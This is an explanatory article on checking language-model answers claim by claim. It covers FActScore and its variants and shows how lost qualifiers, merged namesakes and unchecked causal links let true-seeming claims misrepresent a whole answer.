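# Lost context and unchecked links when answers are split into separate claims

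## What does it mean to check an answer one claim at a time?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question in several paragraphs. Answers this long usually mix true statements with false ones, sometimes within a single sentence, so one verdict of "true" or "false" on the whole answer gives a reader little information. A common remedy is to split the answer into short statements, check each one separately against a trusted source, and combine the verdicts into a score. Research papers mostly call this decompose-then-verify; a plainer name is split-and-verify.

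*Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes the approach as widely adopted among fact-checking methods that use language models. AI companies also grade their own products claim by claim. OpenAI's chart for the GPT-5 generation of models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim.

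### The procedure

The best-known version is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which scored short biographies written by three AI systems against Wikipedia. In its automated form, a program splits each biography into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into short statements. For each statement, a search tool fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. Another model reads the passages and the statement, followed by the words "True or False?", and gives a verdict. The score is the share of statements that pass. Human annotators followed much the same steps, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

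The checker, the person or model that gives the verdict, looks for entailment. A passage entails a claim if the truth of the passage guarantees the truth of the claim. A passage can also contradict a claim, or be neutral and leave it open. *CLATTER* (2025) instructs a model to sort each part of a claim into these three groups, and to accept the claim only if the source entails every part. Min and colleagues combine "contradicted" and "neutral" into one label, not-supported, so an unsupported claim need not be false. When they searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three.

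The short statements are called atomic claims (some papers say atomic facts or subclaims), and each should carry one piece of information. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) require an atomic claim to be indivisible, keep the meaning of the original, state something worth verifying, and make sense without the surrounding text. Their annotators drew 4,956 such claims from 500 Chinese-language answers, nearly ten per answer. These requirements can conflict, because cutting a sentence into the smallest possible pieces removes context, and making each piece readable alone means putting some of it back.

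There is also no agreed size for a claim. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, note that the average number of claims per biography ranges from 20.2 to 32.9 depending on the splitting method, and argue that a claim can be "too atomic". Their alternative is the molecular fact, which has just enough added context to be unambiguous. The problem shows up in one of the worked examples that Min and colleagues gave their splitting model, where the first claim taken from a sentence about a successful producer and engineer is "He is successful."

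### Why split at all?

Short claims are easier to judge than whole answers. This is the main attraction of checking one claim at a time, and it matters most when the checker is less capable than whoever wrote the answer. For example, a checker who couldn't write a biography of an obscure politician may still be able to look up the year he took office. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how a person or a modest model can supervise a system that outperforms them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one family of proposals, which use answers to easier questions to judge a hard one. Split-and-verify is about the simplest scheme of that kind.

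Some evidence suggests that people agree more when they grade smaller units. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared rating each of 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles as a whole with giving every clause in the same summaries a yes-or-no verdict and averaging the verdicts. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between graders was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. On the stories alone, it fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Some of that narrowing probably comes from the averaging, since one stray verdict among many barely changes the mean. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because three graders can all miss the same problem.

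A test by George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, bears more directly on weak checkers. They gave models document summaries from a benchmark, some with a subtle invented detail, and asked which were faithful. ChatGPT scored 61.2% when it reasoned through the whole summary and 71.2% when it judged the claims separately, while the stronger GPT-4 went from 75.5% to 76.2%. Asking ChatGPT to list and verify all the claims at once gave only 63.3%, so most of its gain came from the separation. These models are old, but Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, found a similar benefit for demanding checks. A weaker judge given a few criteria at a time can beat a stronger judge given all of them at once, although the easy fact checks of FActScore showed no such effect. Their judges still saw the whole document,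 which a split-and-verify checker usually does not.

Checking claims one at a time also shows where the errors are. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, splits answers because an unsupported figure is easy to miss in an otherwise well-supported narrative. Min and colleagues tested this benefit by having ChatGPT use Wikipedia passages to correct biographies it had written. Adding the list of claims, each with a human verdict, raised its score for finding the faulty words from 43.9 to 63.5.

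Splitting an answer into claims does not reliably improve checking. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found that splitting rumours from Twitter helped when each subclaim came with its own matched evidence. Repeating the same evidence after every subclaim brought no gain and often made the verdicts worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that different checkers work best with claims of different sizes. Both findings concern how well a checker handles the pieces. Whether correct verdicts on all the pieces give a correct verdict on the whole is a separate question.

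### The score and its hidden assumption

For an answer $y$, let $A_y$ be the list of atomic claims taken from it and $C$ the source they are checked against. FActScore is then

$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so the formula is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A system's overall score is its average over the questions it answered. When people checked the claims, the three 2023 systems scored 42.5% (InstructGPT), 58.3% (ChatGPT) and 71.5% (PerplexityAI, which could search the web).

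Min and colleagues state three assumptions: that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. They also warn that the score may not suit nuanced human writing that deceives on purpose or by implication. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, identify a further, unstated assumption that the formula depends on: "as long as each claim is factual, the combination of those claims is factual."

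Their simplest counterexample is a sentence they made up: because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million. Both facts are right, but the sentence is nonsense. If the splitter extracts only the two facts, the checker finds support for each, and the sentence scores 2/2. If the splitter also lists the causal link as a claim, the checker finds nothing to support it, and the score falls to 2/3.

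Even 2/3 is too high a score for a sentence whose whole point is wrong, and in a longer text the error barely lowers the score. PerplexityAI's biographies contained about 40 claims each. If 40 claims are correct and one false "because" links them, the score is 40/41, or about 98%.

A stricter way of combining the verdicts would fix that only if the link is listed as a claim. *Reasoning-CV* describes a rule under which an answer passes only if every subclaim is true. George and Stuhlmüller multiply the probabilities that the individual claims are correct. The Fuji sentence gets full marks under either rule if only its two facts are listed.

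This is because the Fuji sentence entails its two facts, but the facts don't entail the sentence. A sentence of the form "because A, B" is true only if A and B are both true. Split-and-verify confirms the parts and then treats the whole as confirmed, which reverses the entailment. No known general result seems to justify that last step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers under which splitting a claim into atoms preserves truth.

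### Three ways the parts can misrepresent the whole

The Fuji sentence fails because of a link that nobody checked. Two other things can go wrong when an answer is split into a list of claims, and they need different fixes.

A lost qualifier is a limit, such as a time, place, condition, source or degree of certainty, that disappears when an answer is split into claims. In one of the worked examples that Min and colleagues wrote for their splitting model, the original sentence says that the astronaut Michael Collins was the back-up pilot for Gemini 7, but one of the resulting claims drops "back-up" and says he was the mission's Command Module Pilot. A checker with good evidence would reject that claim, so a correct sentence would lose a point. Another claim says he was Command Module Pilot without naming a mission, and it would pass because Collins held that post on Apollo 11.

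Human annotators were partly protected against this because their instructions told them to read each claim in the context of its sentence. If the sentence says Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize while at the Sorbonne, the claim that she was at the Sorbonne counts as supported only if she was there when she won. The automated checker gets the claim and the Wikipedia passages, but not the sentence. The effect looks modest in biographies. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from one automated checker and attributed 7% of them to context-dependent claims, compared with 70% to passages with no direct evidence. But the sample is small, and biographies are an easy case because nearly every claim has the same subject and the checker already has that person's page.

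A confused referent is a name or word that stands for one person, thing or event in the answer and for another in the evidence. Chiang and Lee's example is a biography of "Dick Hanley" that gives a swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the year of death of a namesake from American football, 1970. Every claim has a Wikipedia page to support it, so the biography scores 100%, yet the man it describes never existed. (Their corrected score, D-FActScore, makes claims that seem to be about one person find their support on one person's page.)

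An unchecked connecting claim is an assertion about how other claims relate, for example through "because", "after" or "therefore", that never reaches the checker. Few readers would fall for the one in the Fuji sentence, but real cases are harder to notice. George and Stuhlmüller read roughly a hundred claims from AI-written summaries of academic papers and found errors they thought they would probably have missed unaided, including summaries that implied a link between two independent findings. A link may also be implied without a connecting word. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) used rearranged stories to show that the order in which a text tells true events can suggest a false cause. Whether a link reaches the checker depends on how the splitter is designed. The claims in *CLAIR-Fin* have no dependency structure, whereas the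 splitting instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) include a step for identifying relationships before the model lists any claims.

Split-and-verify is meant to catch ordinary false claims. For example, one of the biographies in the FActScore study described the baseball player Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when Wikipedia listed him as Pitcher of the Week. The mistake is within a single claim, so a checker with the right page will find it. When the method misses an error like this, the search or the checker is at fault. But if the problem is a lost qualifier, a confused referent or an unchecked connecting claim, the checker can give a defensible verdict on every claim it receives and the total will still misdescribe the answer.

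Checking claims one at a time also misses facts that the answer should have included. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. Its claims may well all be true, and the splitter has dropped nothing, because the missing fact was never in the text. FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, but not recall, the share of what the answer should have stated that it does state. A checker can recover a lost qualifier by rereading the answer, but needs some idea of what a full answer would contain to notice the gap in Mary's story.

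Min and colleagues admit that the boundary between precision and recall is often blurry, and their own instructions can count an omission against precision. If a text says that Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced but not that they remarried, annotators are told to mark the divorce as not-supported, even though the couple did divorce.

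## When does a missing qualifier change whether a claim is true?

A splitter can drop a qualifier without making a true claim false. If the Fed raised interest rates by 0.25% in March, then it raised interest rates in March. The grading guide in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* counts the second statement as a faithful simplification of the first. Whether the loss matters depends on whether it makes the claim stronger or weaker.

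The shorter claim is often weaker than the original, meaning that the original entails it but not the other way round. Weaker claims are easier to support, so errors get through. If the Fed had raised rates by 0.5%, the original sentence would be wrong, but the claim about March would still pass. In other cases the shorter claim is stronger. "If it rains, the match is off" becomes "The match is off", which is false if the match goes ahead on a dry day, even though the original sentence is correct.

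### Six kinds of qualifier

The table gives one example of each kind of qualifier that splitting can remove. The time example comes from the same grading guide, and the place example comes from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025). The other four come from *Claimify*, a Microsoft blog post about the claim-splitting system that Metropolitansky and Larson built. The source and hedge examples are real output from a simple prompt that split a GPT-4o overview of problems in emerging markets into 30 claims.

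| Qualifier | In the answer | After splitting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | James was born in 1998. | James was born. 1998 exists. | Any birth year would pass. |
| Place | John has called for peace (in reply to a question about the Middle East). | John has called for peace. | Peace anywhere would do. |
| Condition | The World Trade Organization (WTO) has supported trade barriers when members broke their obligations. | The WTO has supported trade barriers. | An exception looks like a policy. |
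| Source | The U.N. found that contaminated water in Derna, Libya, made many residents ill. | Contaminated water in Derna, Libya, made many residents ill. | A finding by one body becomes a plain fact. |
| Hedge | Some experts think Argentina's inflation could double to 300%, and others predict more. | Some experts estimate that it could reach 300%. | 300% looks like the top of the range. |
| Comparison class | Cars and trucks together are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. | Cars are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. | Cars alone now have to outrank everything else, including trucks. |

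The last example is the clearest case of a stronger claim. The splitter would produce a matching claim about trucks, and the two cannot both be true. If it also dropped "from transportation", the claim about cars would be true only if cars outranked power stations too.

The WTO example is harder to classify. The short claim is logically weaker, because an organisation that supported trade barriers under some condition did support them. But Microsoft expects a fact-checking system to reject the short claim, since there is plenty of evidence that the WTO works to reduce trade barriers. An unqualified sentence about what an organisation has supported reads as a description of its general policy, so logic alone doesn't predict the verdict.

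A claim's meaning can also change without changing the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson count it as an error when "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" becomes a general statement about light. They do so reasonably, because the original describes what one physicist recognised, but someone checking against a textbook would probably judge both versions true.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove numbers. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), the FActScore method splits a sentence about climate, drops the "1,000" from "1,000 years" and changes what the sentence compares.

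Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured how judging the parts of a claim in isolation, much as in the James example, affects a checker's accuracy. Their baseline method sorts a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each part. On 1,000 short claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the small language model Gemma2-9B was right 88.7% of the time when it judged each claim directly and 61.1% when it judged the parts. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across three models and four datasets, judging the parts lowered accuracy in ten of twelve combinations, and the recheck recovered about half of what those ten had lost. Dey and Collomosse attribute the loss to the rigid slots rather than to splitting itself, so FActScore-style claims, which are usually whole sentences, may well lose less.

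### Does the missing context change the verdict?

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that nobody can reliably tell whether a claim has enough context by looking at it. In one of their examples, a sentence describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. The splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations," which seems complete. But a search might show that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject a claim taken from an accurate sentence. In their second example, the claim is that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. This claim seems incomplete because it doesn't name the court, but the omission is harmless because only one court fits.

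They therefore propose to judge missing context by its effect. It is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. The test of a claim C has three steps:

1. A language model writes C-max, a version of C with as much context as the question and the surrounding text supply. C-max must entail C. In the Smith example, C-max adds that he took this position in the podcast episode on electric vehicles. If there is nothing to add, the test ends here.
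2. A search system looks for evidence twice, once for C and once for C-max.
3. A model decides whether each version has support in its own evidence. If C does, the model also decides whether C's evidence supports C-max. (If C fails there is no need, because evidence too weak for C is too weak for the more demanding C-max.)

This gives seven possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each occurred for claims from Claimify, with Google as the search engine.

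| Outcome | C supported by its evidence? | C-max supported by its evidence? | C-max supported by C's evidence? | Acceptable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C already has all its context | – | – | Yes | 16.3% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 7.9% |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5.8% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | 6.5% |
| 6 | No | Yes | – | No | 5.0% |
| 7 | No | No | – | Yes | 10.8% |

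The John Smith claim would be an outcome 6, where the bare claim fails and the full version passes. In outcome 5 the bare claim passes and the full version fails, so a false statement gets credit. Outcome 4 only looks like a changed verdict, because the search for the bare claim found evidence good enough for both versions and the search for the full version did not. Metropolitansky and Larson count that in favour of the bare claim.

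Outcome 3 is odd because both versions pass. In their example, a sentence describes Miller as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies, and the splitter extracts "Miller has been described as an architect." A search for the short claim finds John Miller, who designs buildings, while a search for the full one finds Stephen Miller, the president's policy adviser. Each version has support, but the verdict on the short claim is right by luck. A score that counts supported claims would not reveal the problem, but anyone who followed the citation would find the wrong man. Outcome 3 is not always this bad, since C's evidence may concern the right person and merely lack a detail that C-max includes.

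### How often it happened

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the test on BingCheck, which contains 396 long answers that Microsoft's Copilot wrote from web searches. They compared Claimify, which also sets aside sentences that remain ambiguous in context, with three other splitters, DnD, SAFE and VeriScore. The share of acceptable outcomes ranged from 78.2% for SAFE to 80.6% for Claimify with Google, and from 78.6% to 80.5% with Bing. When they replaced GPT-4o with models from Mistral and DeepSeek, the range widened to 73.8% to 81.6%.

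Adding the missing context changed the verdict for about 11.5% of Claimify's claims (outcomes 5 and 6 together). Nearly 84% of the claims lacked some context, so the verdict changed for only roughly one in seven of those. At that rate, about two claims in a 20-claim answer would get a different verdict if the checker saw the full version.

These errors mostly cancel out in an average score. The 6.5% of claims that pass too easily raise the score and the 5.0% that fail unfairly lower it, for a net increase of only 1.5 percentage points. A developer comparing two chatbots might not care, but the errors matter more to a reader who wants to know whether a particular claim is right, since about one verdict in nine depends on context the checker wasn't given. With all four splitters and both search engines, outcome 5 was more common than outcome 6, so lost context more often made a claim too easy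 to support than too hard.

### What the test can miss

The 11.5% figure is best treated as a rough estimate. GPT-4o split the answers, wrote each C-max and judged the evidence, so a weakness in the model could affect every stage. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 C-max outputs by hand and found 76 valid. Three of the other four contained information from outside the question and the text, such as the full form of the abbreviation EVSE, and one still lacked context. For the verdicts, they relied on a prompt whose results had agreed well with those of human annotators in earlier work.

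They also added an instruction to that prompt to treat a whole statement as unsupported if any element of it lacks support. This is reasonable, but it means C-max can easily be judged unsupported. The search systems returned short snippets of web pages, and a snippet might confirm Smith's view of regulation without mentioning the podcast. C-max would then fail because of a detail that has little to do with whether the claim is true. Some cases of outcome 5 are probably due to searches that didn't return enough evidence. As in FActScore, "not supported" covers both contradicted and unconfirmed claims, so two versions can "agree" in outcome 7 for different reasons.

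Other features of the test push the estimate down. Before running it, Metropolitansky and Larson removed malformed claims, claims from sentences without factual content, and claims that the original text did not entail, which left 49,791 of 73,229. This screening makes sense for a test in which C-max has to entail C, but it removes many of the cases where a lost qualifier made the claim stronger, such as the claim that cars alone are the largest source of emissions. Those errors appear in a separate measurement, in which between 0.8% (VeriScore) and 10.9% (DnD) of claims did not follow from the text. All four splitters in the test also try to restore missing context. The comparison left out the original FActScore splitter, which does not.

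The model that wrote C-max was given the question and the five preceding sentences. If an answer states a rule and gives the exception one sentence later, C-max leaves out the exception. The model also can't add a qualifier that the answer never contained. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which has no time period and might be true of one year and false of the next. C and C-max would be equally vague, so the test would not detect the problem.

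Dey and Collomosse use the label "undercutter" for a related problem, in which a passage seems to support a claim but the surrounding context, a missing condition or omitted contrary evidence defeats it. They do not expect their remedy, rechecking the evidence against the full claim, to catch these cases, because the full claim doesn't contain the missing condition either.

### Medical advice that depends on the patient

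BingCheck covers a wide range of topics, and many of its sentences are true or false for everyone, but much medical advice holds only for a patient with a certain symptom or test result. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) examined how splitting handles such advice. One sentence they discuss mentions a possible referral to a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. GPT-4o-mini, using the FActScore instructions, split it into three claims.

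Two of the claims drop the "if" and present the tests as rare or uncommon, which the answer only supposed. A careful checker would therefore reject both claims and lower the score of a sensible sentence. The remaining claim, "They may recommend that you see a specialist", has also lost the "if" condition and is now so weak that almost any evidence would support it.

Sometimes the sentence leaves out the condition. Whether "Ice is good for this situation," another of their examples, is true depends on the injury the patient described in the question.

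Huang and colleagues built a splitter, also called MedScore, to deal with these problems. Its instructions describe each kind of faulty claim, and eight worked examples show how to split medical sentences. The model receives each sentence with its context and has to keep each condition with the advice it applies to. It also turns commands such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" into statements that a checker can compare with medical literature.

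The main comparison used 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients. A language model added explanations and words of sympathy to each doctor's reply, and was instructed not to change the recommendations. FActScore's splitter extracted an average of 28.6 claims per reply, MedScore's 13.6 and VeriScore's 3.9.

The researchers then labelled every claim from three replies by hand. Of FActScore's 75 claims, 17 (22.7%) had lost a condition or another modifier, and 14 were valid. Of MedScore's 39 claims, four (10.3%) had lost one, and 28 were valid. None of VeriScore's ten claims had lost a condition, and nine were valid.

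The sample is very small, with only three replies, and they come from the dataset that Huang and colleagues used to develop MedScore, which gives their method an advantage. The gap between 18.7% and 71.8% valid claims is probably too large to be chance, but the exact rates could easily differ on other text.

Despite its clean record, VeriScore found no claims in 14.7% of the doctors' replies and in 53.7% of a second set of answers, written by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers. MedScore found none in 10.1% of that second set. A splitter that skips conditional sentences will never drop a condition, but it also leaves the advice in those sentences unchecked, and in medicine that advice may be the most important part of the answer.

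Even when a claim keeps its condition, someone has to choose what evidence to check it against. Huang and colleagues tried three sources: a model's own knowledge, the doctor's original reply, and a collection of medical texts. They report that the final score varied considerably with both the source and the splitter. A textbook can confirm that doctors refer patients with unusual results to specialists, but not that this patient's results are unusual.

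### When caveats disappear as facts are passed on

A splitter can also keep a caveat by listing it as a separate claim. But nothing then ties the caveat to the claim it limits, so a later summary can include one without the other.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked what happens to such lists when language models discuss them. GPT-5 broke 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles into atomic facts, and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone judges the issue. Several copies of a model then debated a yes-or-no question about each case. Each copy started with some of the facts and an assigned answer, wrote a post, and revised it over three rounds after reading the others' posts. The researchers instructed the models to keep the facts they knew as far as possible.

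Before the debate, the posts together contained nearly all the critical facts. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any post, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose posts. Rewriting alone explains only part of this loss. When copies of GPT-4.1 revised their posts about news stories without seeing anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% when they all read each other's posts. Limiting each revision to one paragraph also encouraged losses. GPT-4.1 lost the most facts, and in a separate test it wrote much shorter summaries than the other two models.

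One of the dilemmas comes from a woman whose boyfriend has let his passport expire. They have paid for a trip abroad, she has reminded him several times, and she asks whether it would be wrong to say nothing more and go without him. In its first post, one copy of GPT-4.1 argued that it would be wrong, and mentioned that the passport had expired in May 2018 and that the couple had argued about it. By the third round it had concluded that her choice wasn't wrong, and its post no longer mentioned the passport.

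The facts that survive can all be true and still give the wrong impression, which a checker that compared each fact with the original text would miss. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the facts remaining in at least one post would seriously mislead a reader about the case. The share of cases where it answered yes rose from 31.0% after the first round to 64.5% after the third for the moral dilemmas, and from 33.9% to 58.4% for the news stories.

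The evidence that lost caveats are the reason is weaker. Cases that kept fewer facts were more often misleading, but the correlation was modest (−0.26 for the dilemmas and −0.31 for the news). Wan and colleagues infer that it also matters which facts disappear, and they name missing caveats, constraints and counterevidence as likely causes. They leave comparing different kinds of lost fact to future work. They report that the surviving facts were somewhat more general than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale of abstraction, which fits the idea that specific conditions are lost first.

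Wan and colleagues also checked whether discussion led to wrong conclusions, using dilemmas that people largely agree on and that a single model judged correctly when given the full text. After discussion, the group's majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. Lost facts may not explain all of these errors, because the models also started with incomplete information and assigned opinions. Combining models from different companies slowed the loss of facts but did not stop it. The researchers suggest giving the models a shared record of the evidence and tracking caveats explicitly, but have not tested either idea.

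## What happens when true claims turn out to be about different people or things?

A claim can keep every qualifier and still pass because the checker found evidence about someone else. This problem affects the Dick Hanley biography, which merged a swimmer with a namesake from American football. Chiang and Lee gave Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, the name and five Wikipedia passages from a search for it, and asked for a biography based only on those passages. A reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

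Splitting the text gives claims such as "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" and "Dick Hanley passed away on December 16, 1970". The second is true of one Dick Hanley and false of the other, and a checker cannot tell from the claim which man the biography was describing. Replacing "he" with the person's name, a common repair for unclear claims, doesn't help here because these claims already contain the full name.

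Min and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they fetched evidence only from the page of the person they had asked about. When several people share a name, there is no obvious page to use, so Chiang and Lee's version of FActScore accepts support from anywhere in Wikipedia. Assuming that the text is about the most famous namesake would often be wrong, because when a model wrote about just one of several namesakes, it picked the one with the most page views only 45% to 55% of the time.

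### Checking a group of claims against one person

D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambig") adds two steps between splitting and checking:

1. Split the paragraph into atomic claims, as FActScore does.
2. Put two claims in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they concern the same individual.
3. Link each group to one real person. The automated version tries the people in the retrieved passages and picks the one whose Wikipedia page supports the most claims in the group.
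4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page and no other.

Suppose the claims $A_y$ from an answer $y$ fall into $N$ groups, $A_{y,1}$ to $A_{y,N}$, and $C_i^*$ is the page for group $i$. Then

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Suppose a biography makes five claims, three supported only by the swimmer's page and two only by the football man's page. FActScore is 5/5. If the text reads as one person's life, all five claims form one group. The group goes to the swimmer, whose page supports more of the claims, so D-FActScore is 3/5.

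Suppose the writer had begun the last two claims with "Another Dick Hanley, who worked in American football". The claims would form two groups, each with its own page, and the score would be (3 + 2)/5, or 100%. Both versions contain the same facts, but only the second lets a reader understand them correctly.

Two biographies from the study show the same contrast. One describes John Hemming, an explorer and historian of the Incas, but gives him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. It scores 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. The other covers two men called Joseph F. Smith, a Mormon leader and a Pennsylvania congressman, and introduces them separately. It scores 87% on both measures.

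Like FActScore, D-FActScore is an average, so if one of 20 claims is really about a namesake, that lowers the score by only five points, however serious the claim is. In December 2025, a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google search brought up AI-generated text that attributed convictions for sex crimes to him. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about someone else, from Newfoundland. According to Futurism's *Fiddled With It*, the two share a name. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reports that MacIsaac sued Google for defamation and ended the lawsuit in August 2026.

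Some mix-ups of this kind are easier to catch. In 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI search summaries had tied two publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked sources contained. A checker that compared the claims with those sources should have rejected them. In a case like MacIsaac's, however, a checker that searches for the name may well find a genuine report of the convictions.

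### How much the scores fell in 2024

To measure how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list everyone who shares a name. The collection, AmbigBio, averages 4.6 people per name. Three freelance fact-checkers then labelled 300 biographies that models wrote for these names, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns of the table are averages per biography.

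| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Llama's biographies nearly always read as if they were about one person, although the facts often came from more than one. ChatGPT usually distinguished people with the same name and described them separately. Llama also scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the biographies and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling people apart.

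The drops are stronger evidence than the reversal. When GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did the splitting, grouping and checking on the same 300 biographies, Tulu was slightly ahead of Llama on both scores. The human labels also have some noise. Two people labelled ten biographies per model, and for Llama they gave the same verdict on only 74.4% of claims, although they agreed at least 90% of the time on how many people a biography seemed to describe.

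The automated version also measured smaller drops than the human annotators did, 8.9 points instead of 16.4 for Llama and 2.4 instead of 6.2 for ChatGPT. Anyone who relies on it will probably underestimate the problem. A larger model didn't help much. Llama-70b-chat scored 86.4 on the automated test with all 500 names, compared with 86.0 for the 13b version.

### Do newer models still merge people and things?

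All of these models are now obsolete; the ChatGPT version dates from March 2023. Tests from 2025 and 2026 use other tasks and measures, so they don't directly show how much higher newer models would score on D-FActScore.

The closest test used agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with tools. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) examined agents' claims to users about the product, flight or account they had selected. They counted a claim as faulty if what the agent had seen about that item didn't support it and the claim met one of three conditions: it was true of another item, it repeated the user's request as if it were a feature of the item, or it contradicted what the agent had seen. Only the first is a confusion about which person or thing a claim describes, as in the Hanley biography.

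The rates varied widely by model and task. On customer-service tasks for a telecom company, 54.1% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27.4% with Llama-3.3-70B contained a faulty claim, and every one of those claims was true of another item. Gemma-4-31B's rate was 0.6%. On retail tasks, Qwen's rate was 3.1%. The fourth set, shopping, had rates of 27% to 47%, but the researchers had enriched it with faulty runs, and most of its errors came from echoing the user's request. All four models have open weights and none is especially large, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

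A run could complete the task and still contain a mix-up. Qwen succeeded in only 41 of its 1,000 telecom runs (4.1%), and about seven of those 41 included a faulty claim.

Zhu and colleagues also built a correction method that follows the same principle as D-FActScore. It keeps the item the agent chose, checks flagged claims only against evidence about that item, and rewrites or deletes those the evidence doesn't support. In shopping, the share of runs with a faulty claim fell from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers had about 81% as many claims as the originals. The researchers measured the improvement mainly with their own detector, plus some checks by hand, so the true share of faulty runs after correction could be higher.

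Other newer models seem more likely to leave a namesake out than to merge two. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as which films the cast members of *City of God* have directed. Films from 2002 and 2011 share that title, and a full answer covers both. GPT-5 gave exactly the right set of answers to 13% of the questions with an ambiguous name and 21% of the others. Across the models tested, typically more than 70% of the answers given were right, and the main problem was missing answers. D-FActScore measures precision, so it would not penalise an answer about only one of the films if every claim in it were accurate.

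Some models deal with the ambiguity by covering several possibilities. When asked who played Santa Claus in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite began by explaining that there are various versions with different actors. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes this example as "shotgun-style". The answer is longer, but a checker can match each actor to the right film.

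Models do much better when their task is to tell namesakes apart. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a database built from a language model's output, with a separate step for deciding whether two entries with the same name refer to the same thing. In samples of 100, 98% of the merged entries belonged together and all of the separated pairs were different. This is encouraging for the linking step in D-FActScore, which is the same kind of task. It also suggests that the Hanley error occurs less because models can't distinguish two people than because they don't do so while writing.

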